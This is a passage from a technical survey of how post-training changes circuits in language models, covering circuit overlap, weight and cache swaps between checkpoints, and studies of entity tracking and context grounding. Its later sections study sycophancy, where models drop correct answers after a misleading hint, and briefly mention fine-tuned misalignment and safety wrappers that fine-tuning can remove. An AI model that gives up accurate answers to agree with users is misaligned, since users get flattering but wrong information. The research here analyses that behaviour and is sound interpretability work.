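The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the circuits. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of eight share 0.06 heads on average, and about 94 per cent of such pairs share none. Six shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. But a circuit with half of all heads would contain about half of any other circuit by chance, and two random circuits of that size have a Jaccard overlap of about 1/3. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found a chemistry circuit that contains 297 of 576 heads, and they report that after reinforcement learning, retained heads outnumber forgotten ones in most layers.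 A random set of the same size would also retain slightly more heads than it lost, about 153 of the 297.

Overlap is easier to distinguish from chance when circuits are small. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with several versions of SFT, DPO and GRPO and studied how it answers when the prompt contradicts a fact it has memorized. In the starting model and six of the trained ones, they disabled each of the 336 attention heads in turn and ranked them by effect. Each trained model's top eight included seven or eight of the starting model's top eight, compared with 0.19 expected by chance. The same procedure picked eight entirely different heads for a task that requires recalling the memorized fact. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the result can't show whether these heads took on this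 role during pretraining.

The formula assumes that every head is equally likely to enter a circuit, but important heads tend to cluster in certain layers. If both sets of eight come from the same eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B, only 256 heads are candidates and the chance overlap rises to 0.25. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares heads between tasks, therefore also uses a random baseline matched by layer. Tied scores can also inflate the overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports a Jaccard overlap of 0.67 between the top heads of two reinforcement learning checkpoints, one of which has 75 per cent sparse weights. Many heads had the same score, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

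A low overlap between two checkpoints needs a reference point, because circuit searches can find different circuits even within one model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits found for variants of the same task, with the same weights, had average Jaccard overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. The overlap expected by chance for circuits of that size is about 0.03. An overlap of 0.5 between a base model and its SFT checkpoint could therefore arise without any change to the circuit, if the prompts differed as much as those variants did.

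*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares circuits of 200 neurons in two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each base model's circuit shares only 8 to 29 per cent of its neurons with the tuned version's, which the paper interprets as fine-tuning replacing the circuit. But in Llama-3.2-1B, the two refusal circuits share 17 neurons, well above chance. Two random sets of 200 from the model's 131,072 MLP neurons would share 0.3 on average, or 1.6 if all of them came from the last three layers, where most of the selected neurons are. Repeating the search on a single checkpoint would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the search.

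### From membership to roles

To compare roles, researchers have to measure what the shared components do. When Gupta and Gupta disabled the top eight heads for the conflict task together, the logit difference fell by 6.76 on that task but by only 0.35 on the recall task. Disabling the recall heads lowered it by 6.79 on recall and 1.90 on the conflict task. The two sets have different functions, though the recall heads also contribute somewhat to the conflict task.

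One can also compare the vectors that a head adds to the residual stream. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* counts a head as shared between two tasks only if these vectors point in similar directions, and the same criterion would work for two checkpoints. For edges, Makou and colleagues compared how the measured effect of a shared edge is distributed over the token positions. The distributions were almost identical in circuits found with rare tokens and circuits found with common ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.98 or more, so the shared edges acted at the same places in the prompt.

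Role labels contain errors. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between the prompt and the model's memory. It checked its role labels with path patching, which agreed with the labels for 14 to 18 heads in each set of 20. A head whose label changes between checkpoints may therefore have been mislabelled in one of them.

### Moving parts between checkpoints

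Researchers can test interchangeability directly by taking a part from one checkpoint, the donor, and putting it into another, the recipient. Unlike ordinary activation patching, which uses one model and two prompts, this test uses two models and one prompt, so any difference comes from the weights.

| Intervention | Taken from the donor | Left to the recipient | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
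| Cross-model activation patching | an internal state at chosen positions in one layer | all later computation | the state at one place, however it arose |
| Copying head weights | some or all of a head's matrices | the head's input and all other weights | the head's own learned change |
| Swapping attention patterns | the attention weights in chosen layers | the values, the MLPs and all other layers | where the heads copy from |
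| Model stitching | all layers below a boundary | all layers above it | the depth at which a change arises |
| Exchanging stored states | the keys and values of earlier tokens | the processing of the current token | the processing of earlier tokens |

Cross-model activation patching can target a single head, as in an entity-tracking study that Loos and Eberle cite, or the whole residual stream. Laubrock runs the donor checkpoint on a prompt, saves its residual stream after a chosen layer, and inserts it into the recipient at selected token positions, such as those of the statement or the question after it. This shows where in the prompt the checkpoints differ at that depth, but not which weights caused the difference, because the residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier layers.

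Copying a head's weights from one checkpoint to another separates changes in the head itself from changes in its input. Gupta and colleagues copied the query and output matrices of selected heads. They tested the key and value matrices separately because several heads in Llama models share one set, so copying it also alters neighbouring heads.

In the attention-pattern swap, both checkpoints were run on the same prompt and the donor's attention weights were recorded. The recipient was then rerun with those attention weights in six layers, but still computed its own values. As a check, a checkpoint was given its own recorded patterns, which reproduced its logits to four decimal places. Queries, keys and values were also swapped separately to see which of them accounted for the difference. Like an activation, an attention pattern depends on all the layers before it, so a successful swap doesn't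 mean that training changed the query or key matrices in those six layers.

Model stitching is the special case of cross-model patching in which the donor's residual stream replaces the recipient's at every position. Laubrock joined the layers without training an adapter between them, because both checkpoints descend from the same pretrained weights and should represent information similarly. He checked this by comparing how the two checkpoints arrange their activations for the same inputs, and by testing whether the stitched models still predict ordinary text. He also moved the boundary between the two checkpoints' layers to either end of the network, where a stitched model should behave almost like one of the originals. In 15 of 16 cases, its sensitivity (how well its answers separate the two classes of text, on a scale where 0 is chance) was within 0.05 of that original's. He then used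 stitching to find the depth at which SFT changed the models' judgments.

### Exchanging the stored states of earlier tokens

While a model generates text, it keeps a KV cache, which stores the keys and values of the tokens it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a standard transformer, earlier positions can influence later ones only through these keys and values. Swapping the caches of the two checkpoints therefore separates fine-tuning's effect on how the model processes the prompt from its effect on how the model generates each new token from the cache.

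Loos and Eberle used LoRA to fine-tune three instruction-tuned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours each, then swapped caches between each fine-tuned model and the instruction-tuned model it started from (here called the base model). If the base model shows the behaviour when it uses the fine-tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient for the behaviour. If the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it uses the base model's cache, it relies on its own cache. These tests correspond to denoising and noising, respectively.

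For most behaviours the answers matched. Style conventions, such as always replying in German, mostly moved with the cache and disappeared without it. Dispositions, such as giving harmful answers after training on bad medical advice, did the same to a large extent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2 per cent of the time and the base model never did. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, it gave them 4.8 per cent of the time. Skills, such as extracting records in JSON format, mostly depended on the fine-tuned weights during generation. Written-out reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B fit neither pattern, because either the cache or the weights were enough to produce it.

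Loos and Eberle then exchanged the cache one token at a time and found that a few positions account for most of the shift in the model's predictions. Many of these positions are in the system prompt or the chat template, including the last token before the answer. Those tokens were the same in every training example. They propose that fine-tuning can store a behaviour at positions the model always sees, and that the model retrieves it when processing later tokens. This may depend on how gentle the training is, since models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning seemed to rely less on their caches. An exchange can also damage the model. On one parsing task, fine-tuned models given the base model's cache for both prompt and answer got stuck in repetition in 17 to 41 per cent of completions, so part of the apparent loss of skill was a general breakdown.

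### How much of the difference moves

An exchange rarely turns one checkpoint fully into the other, so researchers measure how far it goes. Gupta and colleagues use $M$, the fraction of the stage difference that the intervention moves:

$$M = \frac{\text{swapped} - \text{recipient}}{\text{donor} - \text{recipient}}.$$

This is the recovery formula from activation patching, with two checkpoints in place of two prompts. Suppose a misleading hint raises the probability of a wrong answer by 0.20 in a DPO checkpoint and by 0.30 in the RLVR checkpoint trained from it. Patching the RLVR checkpoint's attention patterns into the DPO checkpoint increases the hint's effect there from 0.20 to 0.27, so $M$ = (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.7. Patching the DPO checkpoint's patterns into the RLVR checkpoint reduces the effect there from 0.30 to 0.24, so $M$ = (0.24 − 0.30) / (0.20 − 0.30) = 0.6. The two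 results can differ because the rest of the network differs between the checkpoints.

An $M$ of 0 means the recipient did not move towards the donor, and 1 means it reached the donor's level. If $M$ is above 1 or below 0, the hybrid is outside the range of the two checkpoints. Like recoveries, the values for several parts need not add up to 1.

$M$ becomes unreliable when the stage difference is small. If the checkpoints differ by 0.02 and the swap moves the recipient by 0.01, $M$ is 0.5, but an error of 0.01 in the swapped value could make it 0 or 1. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, which scaled attention to the hint, the stage difference was about 0.06 and the 95 per cent confidence interval for $M$ ran from 0.50 to 1.52. They also swapped random sets of layers, because any disturbance might move the recipient towards the donor by chance.

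### What a failed transfer shows

SFT could train an early MLP to signal that Rome and France do not match, and a late head to carry this signal to the question mark. Copying only the late head into the base model would then give $M$ = 0, because the base model's early layers do not produce the signal. Copying only the MLP would also give $M$ = 0, because the base model's late head does not carry the signal to the question mark. Training changed both parts, but the behaviour transfers only when they are copied together.

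Copying a component's weights from one checkpoint into another may leave behaviour unchanged, but this does not prove that the component is the same in both, because the copied weights still act on inputs from the recipient's other layers. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for selected heads into aligned models and found that the models followed misleading hints about as often as before. They conclude only that these weights do not account for the difference in behaviour. The heads may still have changed in other ways, or they may receive different input.

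A null result also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect. Gupta and colleagues provided it by copying the early layers of an SFT model into its base model, which made the base model give in more often. They consider the results of copying heads from aligned models into base models weak evidence, because the base models answered few questions correctly in the chat template even without a hint. Laubrock notes that an exchange can also do slight damage without lowering the score when a checkpoint already separates the two classes perfectly.

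### Late changes can depend on earlier ones

The imaginary MLP and head have a counterpart in released models. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether the late layers of a post-trained model have their effect only when its own earlier layers supply the input. He joined the earlier layers $U$ and late layers $L$ of a base model $B$ and its descendant $D$ in all four combinations. For each prompt he found the first token on which the two models disagree, and let $Y(U, L)$ be the logit of the descendant's choice minus that of the base model's. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers is then

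$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B),$$

and the difference $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$ measures how much the late change depends on the descendant's earlier layers.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the late layers added an average of 2.44 logits when they followed the instruction-tuned model's earlier layers but only 0.76 when they followed the base model's. The difference, $C$, was 1.68, and it was positive in all five pairs and at every boundary Zhou tried. Moving only the late layers into the base model would have shown less than a third of their effect in the instruction-tuned model.

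OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, gave a different result. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's earlier layers and 3.28 when they followed its own. A large late change can therefore take effect without the earlier changes from the same training. On a broader set of prompts, seven descendants of the same base model had values of $C$ from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tülu 3 model. Tülu 3's value was 0.46 after SFT and rose to 1.73 after DPO before reaching its final level, though Zhou does not attribute each increase to the method used at that stage.

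These models differ in their data, objectives and training history, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, training pairs of LoRA models to give identical responses in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model of each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to meaningless codes such as "DAX". Learning the codes raised $C$ in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The increases ranged from 2.09 to 9.50 logits, and in two of the three Llama runs $C$ stayed negative even with the codes. Still, two models trained to produce the same responses had split the computation differently between early and late layers.

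Zhou's measure covers the choice of one token, mostly on prompts without a chat template, and doesn't identify a circuit. It is still relevant to claims that post-training changed a model's late layers. A researcher who describes such a change as a self-contained mechanism also has to show that it works on the state produced by the base model's earlier layers.

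## Strengthening, selecting, wrapping and bypassing existing mechanisms

Zhou's experiments show that post-training can change how a model's layers work together, but not whether the base model already had the mechanism behind the trained behaviour. Fine-tuning can use an existing mechanism in at least four ways, or it can build a new one.

Strengthening makes existing components better at what they already do. In the Rome example, heads that carried a weak signal of the verdict to the question mark in the base model would carry a clear one after SFT. Selecting changes which of several existing circuits a prompt activates. The base model might have one circuit for continuing the text as a quiz and another for evaluating the statement, and SFT might make the prompt activate the second. Wrapping leaves the old circuit unchanged and adds a small mechanism that changes its result. A model trained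 to answer "Yes" or "No" could still compute "True" or "False" and convert it in the last layers. Bypassing leaves the old components intact but inactive. If the base model had heads that repeat any country the user names, training might change their input so that they no longer activate.

These categories overlap, since a model that bypasses one circuit usually has to select another. Still, each predicts different experimental results.

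| Relation to the base model | Evidence for it | What else could explain the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The base model's circuit still works after training, its parts keep their roles, and moving their new outputs into the base model improves it | Changes in components outside the circuit |
| Selecting | Another prompt or a patched state triggers the circuit in the base model | The circuit also changed internally |
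| Wrapping | Removing a few components brings the old behaviour back | The removal has wider effects than intended |
| Bypassing | The old components are intact but inactive, and reactivating them brings the old behaviour back | Other changes cause most of the effect |
| Building | The behaviour survives when the base model's circuit is disabled, and nothing triggers it in the base model | The search missed a weak earlier version |

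### Strengthening: entity tracking in Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known case of strengthening. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, a base model from 2023, named the right object 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. Although the task has no obvious connection to arithmetic, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it, reached 82 per cent.

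Using path patching, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. It has four groups:

- Five structure readers collect information at an earlier mention of the box's letter.
- Twenty position detectors, at the letter in the question, work out where in the list the object stands.
- Seven position transmitters bring this position to the last token.
- Forty value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

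By patching between prompts, the researchers found that the circuit passes on a position, not the object's name or the box's letter. Suppose the original prompt asks about the first box, and a second prompt, with different objects and letters, asks about the third. When the researchers patch the outputs of the detectors or transmitters from the second prompt into the original, the model tends to name the third object in the original list. The same heads had the same roles in the fine-tuned models, but the value fetchers retrieved the object more accurately. The researchers labeled the structure readers from their attention patterns alone, because none of the patching tests revealed what these heads carry.

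Prakash and colleagues then ran the Llama-7B circuit inside each fine-tuned model, holding all other heads at their average outputs. They also repeated the search in Goat-7B and tested the circuit they found there in all four models.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | With only Llama-7B's circuit | With only Goat-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
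| Goat-7B | arithmetic (LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic (all weights) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The old circuit accounts for 88 to 97 per cent of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size score close to zero. But in Goat-7B it accounts for less than half of the improvement, raising accuracy from 0.66 to 0.73, while the full model reaches 0.82. The rest of the improvement depends on other heads. Goat-7B's own circuit has 175 heads and keeps 54 of the original 72 in the same group, so retention is 0.75 but the Jaccard overlap is only 0.28. Prakash and colleagues interpret the larger circuit as a sign that fine-tuning added components.

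Two details weaken that interpretation. Path patching ranks heads but sets no cut-off, and the researchers started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B before pruning, so part of the growth comes from the larger starting set. The last column of the table also shows that Goat-7B's circuit works in the untuned Llama-7B, where it scores 0.77, better than the full model. The researchers suspect this is because the full model contains heads that work against the right answer. Many of the heads that fine-tuning seemed to add could therefore have helped with the task already.

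To find which step fine-tuning had improved, the researchers replaced the outputs of Llama-7B's heads with those of Goat-7B's heads on the same prompts. Replacing only the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's, and replacing the position transmitters' outputs produced a smaller but substantial gain. The base model can therefore use the fine-tuned heads' outputs. But the value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs include the effects of any improvements in earlier heads. The study also left all MLPs running throughout, so it would have missed a new mechanism in the MLPs.

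### Wrapping and bypassing

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen, because nobody knows in advance which mechanisms pretraining has built in a model like Llama-7B. They compiled some of these transformers with Tracr, a library that turns a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

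In the main experiment, a transformer learned to count letters in a string. In one version, 99.9 per cent of its counting prompts asked about the letter *a* and 0.1 per cent about *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. It apparently learned this shortcut, since it did well only on strings with that pattern.

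They tested in three ways whether the old ability was still there:

1. Pruning. They searched for neurons whose removal improved the counting of *a*. Removing only 5 to 15 neurons was enough to recover the ability after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, and the model got worse at counting *b*.
2. Probing. Linear probes could usually still read the number of *a*s from the intermediate layers about as well as before fine-tuning.
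3. Reverse fine-tuning. They trained the model to count *a* again. It relearned this in about 3,000 steps, while a model that had first learned to count *b* needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When *b* had been common in pretraining, relearning took only 100 to 1,000 steps.

The pruning result is the strongest evidence for a wrapper, because the pruned model uses the old count to answer. The advantage in relearning is modest in the hardest case.

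Jain and colleagues repeated the probing and reverse fine-tuning on small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. The most effective procedure cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, the same as in a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, the share was 56 per cent in the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent in the control, so fine-tuning had left something in the model that helped it relearn twists quickly. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81 per cent to the fine-tuned model's 75. The researchers warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper in the same way while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose.

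The wrapper result depends on how the researchers trained the models. They used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining, as developers often do. The compiled models let them see where the counting heads attend, and after most fine-tuning runs these heads still attended to *a*. But the attention pattern changed when the researchers used the higher learning rate and the data contained no shortcut. Fine-tuning can therefore replace part of a computation when the old computation doesn't help with the new task and the updates are large enough.

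Andrew Lee and colleagues described a bypass in a 2024 case study of DPO and toxicity. As Gupta and Gupta summarize it, DPO made the model less toxic by bypassing existing capabilities rather than removing them, and those capabilities remained recoverable. Wrapping also leaves the unwanted ability in the weights, but unlike a bypassed circuit, a wrapped one still runs.

Recovering a capability doesn't show how much of the change in behaviour is due to the bypass. To measure that, researchers would have to reactivate the old components in the trained model and see how far toxicity returns to its original level. Any remaining difference could come from many small changes elsewhere.

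### Selecting: how instructions choose a circuit

An instruction-tuned model can do different things with the same input, depending on the instruction before it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2, using pairs of tasks that differ only in the instruction. For example, given the adjective "big", the model should produce "bigger" under one instruction and "small" under the other.

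They first tested whether the model processes the instruction before it reaches the adjective. They saved the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, then ran the model without the instruction, on only a filler token followed by the adjective. Patching the saved states into the filler token moved the right answer up the model's ranking. The state at that one position, which they call an instruction vector, therefore contains usable information about the task.

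Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity. When the instruction was to say whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 together in the 1B post-trained models improved the rank of the right answer far more than patching either alone. Superadditivity is a problem for methods that score one component at a time, because they give a low score to a component that matters only in combination with others.

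Linear probes could identify the task from these states with over 98 per cent accuracy in all checkpoints, including the base model, so post-training did not create the distinction between tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that post-training taught the model to use this distinction to choose between circuits in later layers, and that instruction tuning is necessary for this.

Their evidence for selection comes from tracing paths through the network. For a given input, each MLP and each rescaling step acts approximately like a fixed matrix, so the forward pass becomes a sum of paths from input tokens to the output. The researchers followed attention only to the most attended tokens, kept the paths that put the right answer among the top 100 tokens, and recorded which heads those paths went through. The table shows the Jaccard overlap between the heads recorded for the two adjective tasks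 in the 1B models, measured at the end of the instruction. The first number in each cell comes from following only the most attended token, and the second from following the two most attended.

| Checkpoint | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
| SFT | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| DPO | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.83 |

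If post-training introduced selection, the two tasks should use similar heads throughout the base model and different heads in the later layers of the SFT and DPO models. Layers 6 to 9 fit this prediction, since the overlap is lower after post-training under both settings. Layers 10 to 15 don't fit it, because the tasks differ most in the base model when two tokens are followed. The base model already seems to use partly different heads for the two instructions, and post-training seems to make the separation stronger or earlier. That would be a change in selection, but these numbers don't justify the word "indispensable".

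The path analysis also involves no interventions. To show that the instruction vector selects the circuit, researchers could patch the vector for "state the antonym" into a prompt that asks for the comparative and check whether the active heads change along with the answer. The patching experiments changed the answer, but the researchers did not trace the heads in those runs.

### One checkpoint, nine training recipes

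Most of these studies compare a starting model with only a few models trained from it. Gupta and Gupta trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and asked whether they improved at context grounding through the same mechanisms. Context grounding means following the prompt when it contradicts a fact the model has memorized.

They measured it by collecting 1,089 facts that the starting model knew, putting a false version of each in the prompt, and counting how often the model answered from the prompt and how often from memory. The update rate is the number of answers from the prompt divided by the total from either source. It was 0.558 in the starting model. The table gives the change for each recipe in one training run and, where available, the average change over four runs with different random seeds.

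| Recipe | Change in one run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | +0.011 | +0.006 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses evidence | +0.036 | +0.017 |
| GRPO, extra reward for citations | +0.004 | – |
| GRPO, extra reward for useful context | +0.018 | – |
| GRPO, reward for the prompt's false answer | +0.008 | – |
| SFT without conflicts (control) | +0.025 | – |
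| SFT on a mix with conflicts | +0.044 | +0.047 |
| SFT, 78 per cent conflicts | +0.062 | +0.063 |
| DPO on conflicts | +0.087 | +0.092 |

SFT without any conflicting prompts, the control, already helped a little, and training mostly on conflicts added a further 0.044. DPO's advantage was much larger on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs. There it raised the update rate from 0.586 to 0.964, and gains across five models from three families ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. The smaller gain on the first test better indicates how DPO affects behavior on prompts unlike its training data.

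The GRPO runs did improve at answering correctly, which most of them rewarded. With that reward, the score on a question-answering test rose from 0.442 to 0.563. But the runs may have had little training signal for grounding, because all eight sampled answers earned the same reward for about 61 per cent of the training prompts, which made the advantages zero. To address this, the researchers first fine-tuned on 200 examples, which made answers that follow the prompt more common and raised the update rate by 0.023. GRPO then added only 0.001, but about 62 per cent of prompts still gave no training signal. The result therefore applies to these recipes and is only weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do with a reward that varied more between answers to the same prompt.

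### A direction from before training

Gupta and Gupta found that the heads that matter most for grounding were nearly the same in the starting model and the trained models they examined. They also computed a direction in the starting model. They took its average state at the last token, in layer 21 of 28, on items where it followed the prompt, and subtracted the average on items where it followed memory. The same calculation in four trained models gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.915 and 0.984.

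They then steered in both directions on ConFiQA items, counting how often the model clearly followed the prompt on facts it knew. Adding the direction to the starting model raised this rate from 0.467 to 0.569, while random directions of the same length had no such effect. The DPO model scored 0.759 on the same items, so steering recovered 35 per cent of its gain over the starting model. Stronger steering recovered 40 per cent but failed a check for side effects. The weaker steering helped on 10.2 per cent of the items and did no harm on the rest.

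Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The DPO model's rate was 0.425 with the direction subtracted and 0.701 with a random direction subtracted. In the model trained mostly on conflicts, the rates were 0.267 and 0.672. Gupta and Gupta conclude that the gains depend on the earlier direction.

The addition is better evidence for this than the subtraction. After the subtraction, the SFT model followed the prompt far less often than the starting model had on nearly identical items, so the subtraction must have disrupted grounding that existed before training as well as what training added. It therefore can't isolate the gain. In the DPO model, 41 per cent of answers followed neither source clearly, compared with 27 per cent under a random direction. Subtracting the direction from the starting model by the same amount would show how much of the drop is specific to the trained models.

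Adding the direction shows that part of DPO's effect was available in the starting model, but it leaves about 65 per cent of the effect unexplained at the safe dose. The rest could come from the trained model using the same direction more selectively than steering, which pushes every item equally, or from something else that training changed. A second direction, which represents whether the prompt contains any context, also affects grounding. When the researchers added one direction and removed the other, the added one kept its effect in three of four tests. Training could therefore have changed grounding through a direction that the main analysis did not measure.

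During DPO, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 0.577 to 0.932 in the first 160 of 800 steps, while the direction hardly changed. This is consistent with strengthening or selecting an existing mechanism, but as with the shared heads, it doesn't show that the mechanism dates from pretraining. The recipes also differed in objective, data and amount of training, so the ranking in the table can't be attributed to SFT, DPO or GRPO alone. Finally, the score is based on matching words in the answer, and it agreed only moderately with a language model's judgments of the same answers.

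### Whether fine-tuning builds anything new

Other studies reach similar conclusions about different behaviours. Gupta and colleagues find that the heads that follow misleading hints originate in base models, and Gupta and Gupta cite work in which reasoning training repurposes base-model representations. Reuse is easier to find with these methods than new structure is, so the results don't establish that post-training only reuses what pretraining built.

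The entity-tracking study tests whether the base model's circuit still works. A positive result shows that the old heads suffice for most of the behaviour. The test can't reveal a new circuit that produces the same answers alongside the old one, because it disables all other heads. Gupta and Gupta avoid this problem by searching each trained model separately, but they compare only the eight heads with the largest individual effects. Because of superadditivity, this ranking can miss heads that matter only together. Comparing heads also doesn't show whether training rewired the connections between them.

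The amount of training matters too. The SFT runs on Qwen used 1,500 examples, compared with millions for OLMo 3 Think, and the GRPO runs lasted 200 steps. A model that trains briefly at a low learning rate has little opportunity to build new mechanisms. But measuring the size of the weight change is a poor substitute for examining the model's mechanisms. In Gupta and Gupta's comparison, both SFT controls changed the weights more than either DPO model did, but had smaller effects on grounding.

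The strongest counterexample among these studies is the compiled counter of Jain and colleagues. Its original program is known exactly, and its attention changed when the old computation no longer helped, but it is a tiny artificial model. The larger circuit in Goat-7B is more realistic but less convincing, because much of it also works in the base model. In OLMo 2 1B, the most effective layers for patching the antonym instruction were 1, 14 and 15 in the base model and 3, 14 and 15 after both SFT and DPO. This suggests that training changed where the model prepares the instruction, but not what the instruction vector does.

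Zhou's experiment with meaningless codes such as "DAX" comes closer to a clear case of a newly built mechanism in a full-sized language model. No base model could have linked "DAX" to the right output format, so training must have built at least that link. But the model could already write in formats such as JSON, so the new link may only have selected that ability. Many apparent cases of new mechanisms could likewise be new triggers attached to old circuits.

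To show that training built more than a trigger, researchers would need a behaviour that no prompt or steering can produce in the base model, and that persists in the trained model when they disable the closest base-model circuit. They could then use a control model without the relevant pretraining, as in the story experiment, to test whether earlier learning helped the trained model learn the behaviour. None of these studies combines all three tests.

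## One circuit followed through every stage: answers swayed by hints

Most of the studies so far compare a starting model only with its finished descendants, so they don't show at which stage a mechanism changed. Gupta and colleagues follow one circuit through the successive training stages of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They study a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In this form, a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. Many researchers blame preference training for this, since people who rate responses may reward agreement.

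### Cues, caving and susceptibility

A cue is text that points to one answer option without giving real evidence for it. This made-up prompt has the form of the study's questions:

> Which country is Rome in?
> (A) Greece (B) France (C) Spain (D) Italy
> I think the answer is B.
> Answer with a single letter.

If the model answers D without the third line and B with it, it has caved. The caving rate is the share of such switches among the questions that the model gets right without the cue. Susceptibility also counts smaller shifts. For a cue that points to option $X$, it is

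$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{with cue}) - p(X \mid \text{without cue}).$$

If the cue raises the probability of B from 0.05 to 0.35 while D remains the most likely answer at 0.5, the susceptibility is 0.30, even though the model has not switched its answer to B.

Gupta and colleagues use four main types of cue: a suggested answer like the one above, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example showing the same question with a wrong label. Post-trained models prompted in their chat templates switched to the cued answer 4 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the cue.

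A model's caving rate depends on how far the suggestion moves it and on how strongly it favored its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measure the two separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose post-training raises the gap on a question from 2 to 4 and the push from 2.5 to 3.5. The model then stops caving on that question, even though the suggestion now moves it further.

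### The heads that carry the cue

To find the circuit, Gupta and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time from the prompt without the cue into the prompt with it, and counted how many answers returned to the correct option. They then patched the eight highest-ranked heads together on held-out cases of caving. Pooled over the four cue types, this reversed 92 per cent of the cases in Llama 3.1 8B, 85 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 69 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Patching random sets of heads reversed far fewer. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads.

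The circuit is less compact in Qwen2.5-14B, where the top eight heads reversed 44 per cent of the cases and the top 16 reversed 58 per cent. No single head seems essential. In four of five models, disabling the most important head found in a search lowered caving by at most one percentage point more than disabling a random head did.

The researchers sort the heads into two roles. A reader attends most often to the letter of the cued option. A writer has a large effect on the answer, but its strongest attention usually falls elsewhere. There is only thin evidence for what the names suggest, that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers. The researchers tested this path only in Gemma 2 2B, where patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 cases. With the writers frozen at their values from the cued prompt, the same patch reversed only 1, so the readers act through the writers. But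 patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 cases, and only 3 when the writers were frozen, so the writers collect signals from other heads too. In Llama, two of the three writers are in layer 15 and the readers are in layers 16, 18 and 20, so those two writers can't receive anything from the readers, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones.

A reader's attention also partly reflects the model's own choice of answer. When Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 chose a given wrong letter without any cue, the readers attended most to that letter in 22 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent when the model answered correctly.

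The evidence for the writers is better. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), a separate study, describes a few "decision heads" that copy whichever option they attend to. Patching only these heads' attention patterns, while leaving the values unchanged, supports the view that persuasion works largely by redirecting their attention. Gupta and colleagues point out that the main decision heads are at the same positions as the strongest heads in their own study: layer 17, head 24 in Llama 3 8B (the predecessor of the Llama model they used) and layer 18, head 19 in OLMo 2 7B.

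### Why base models can seem immune

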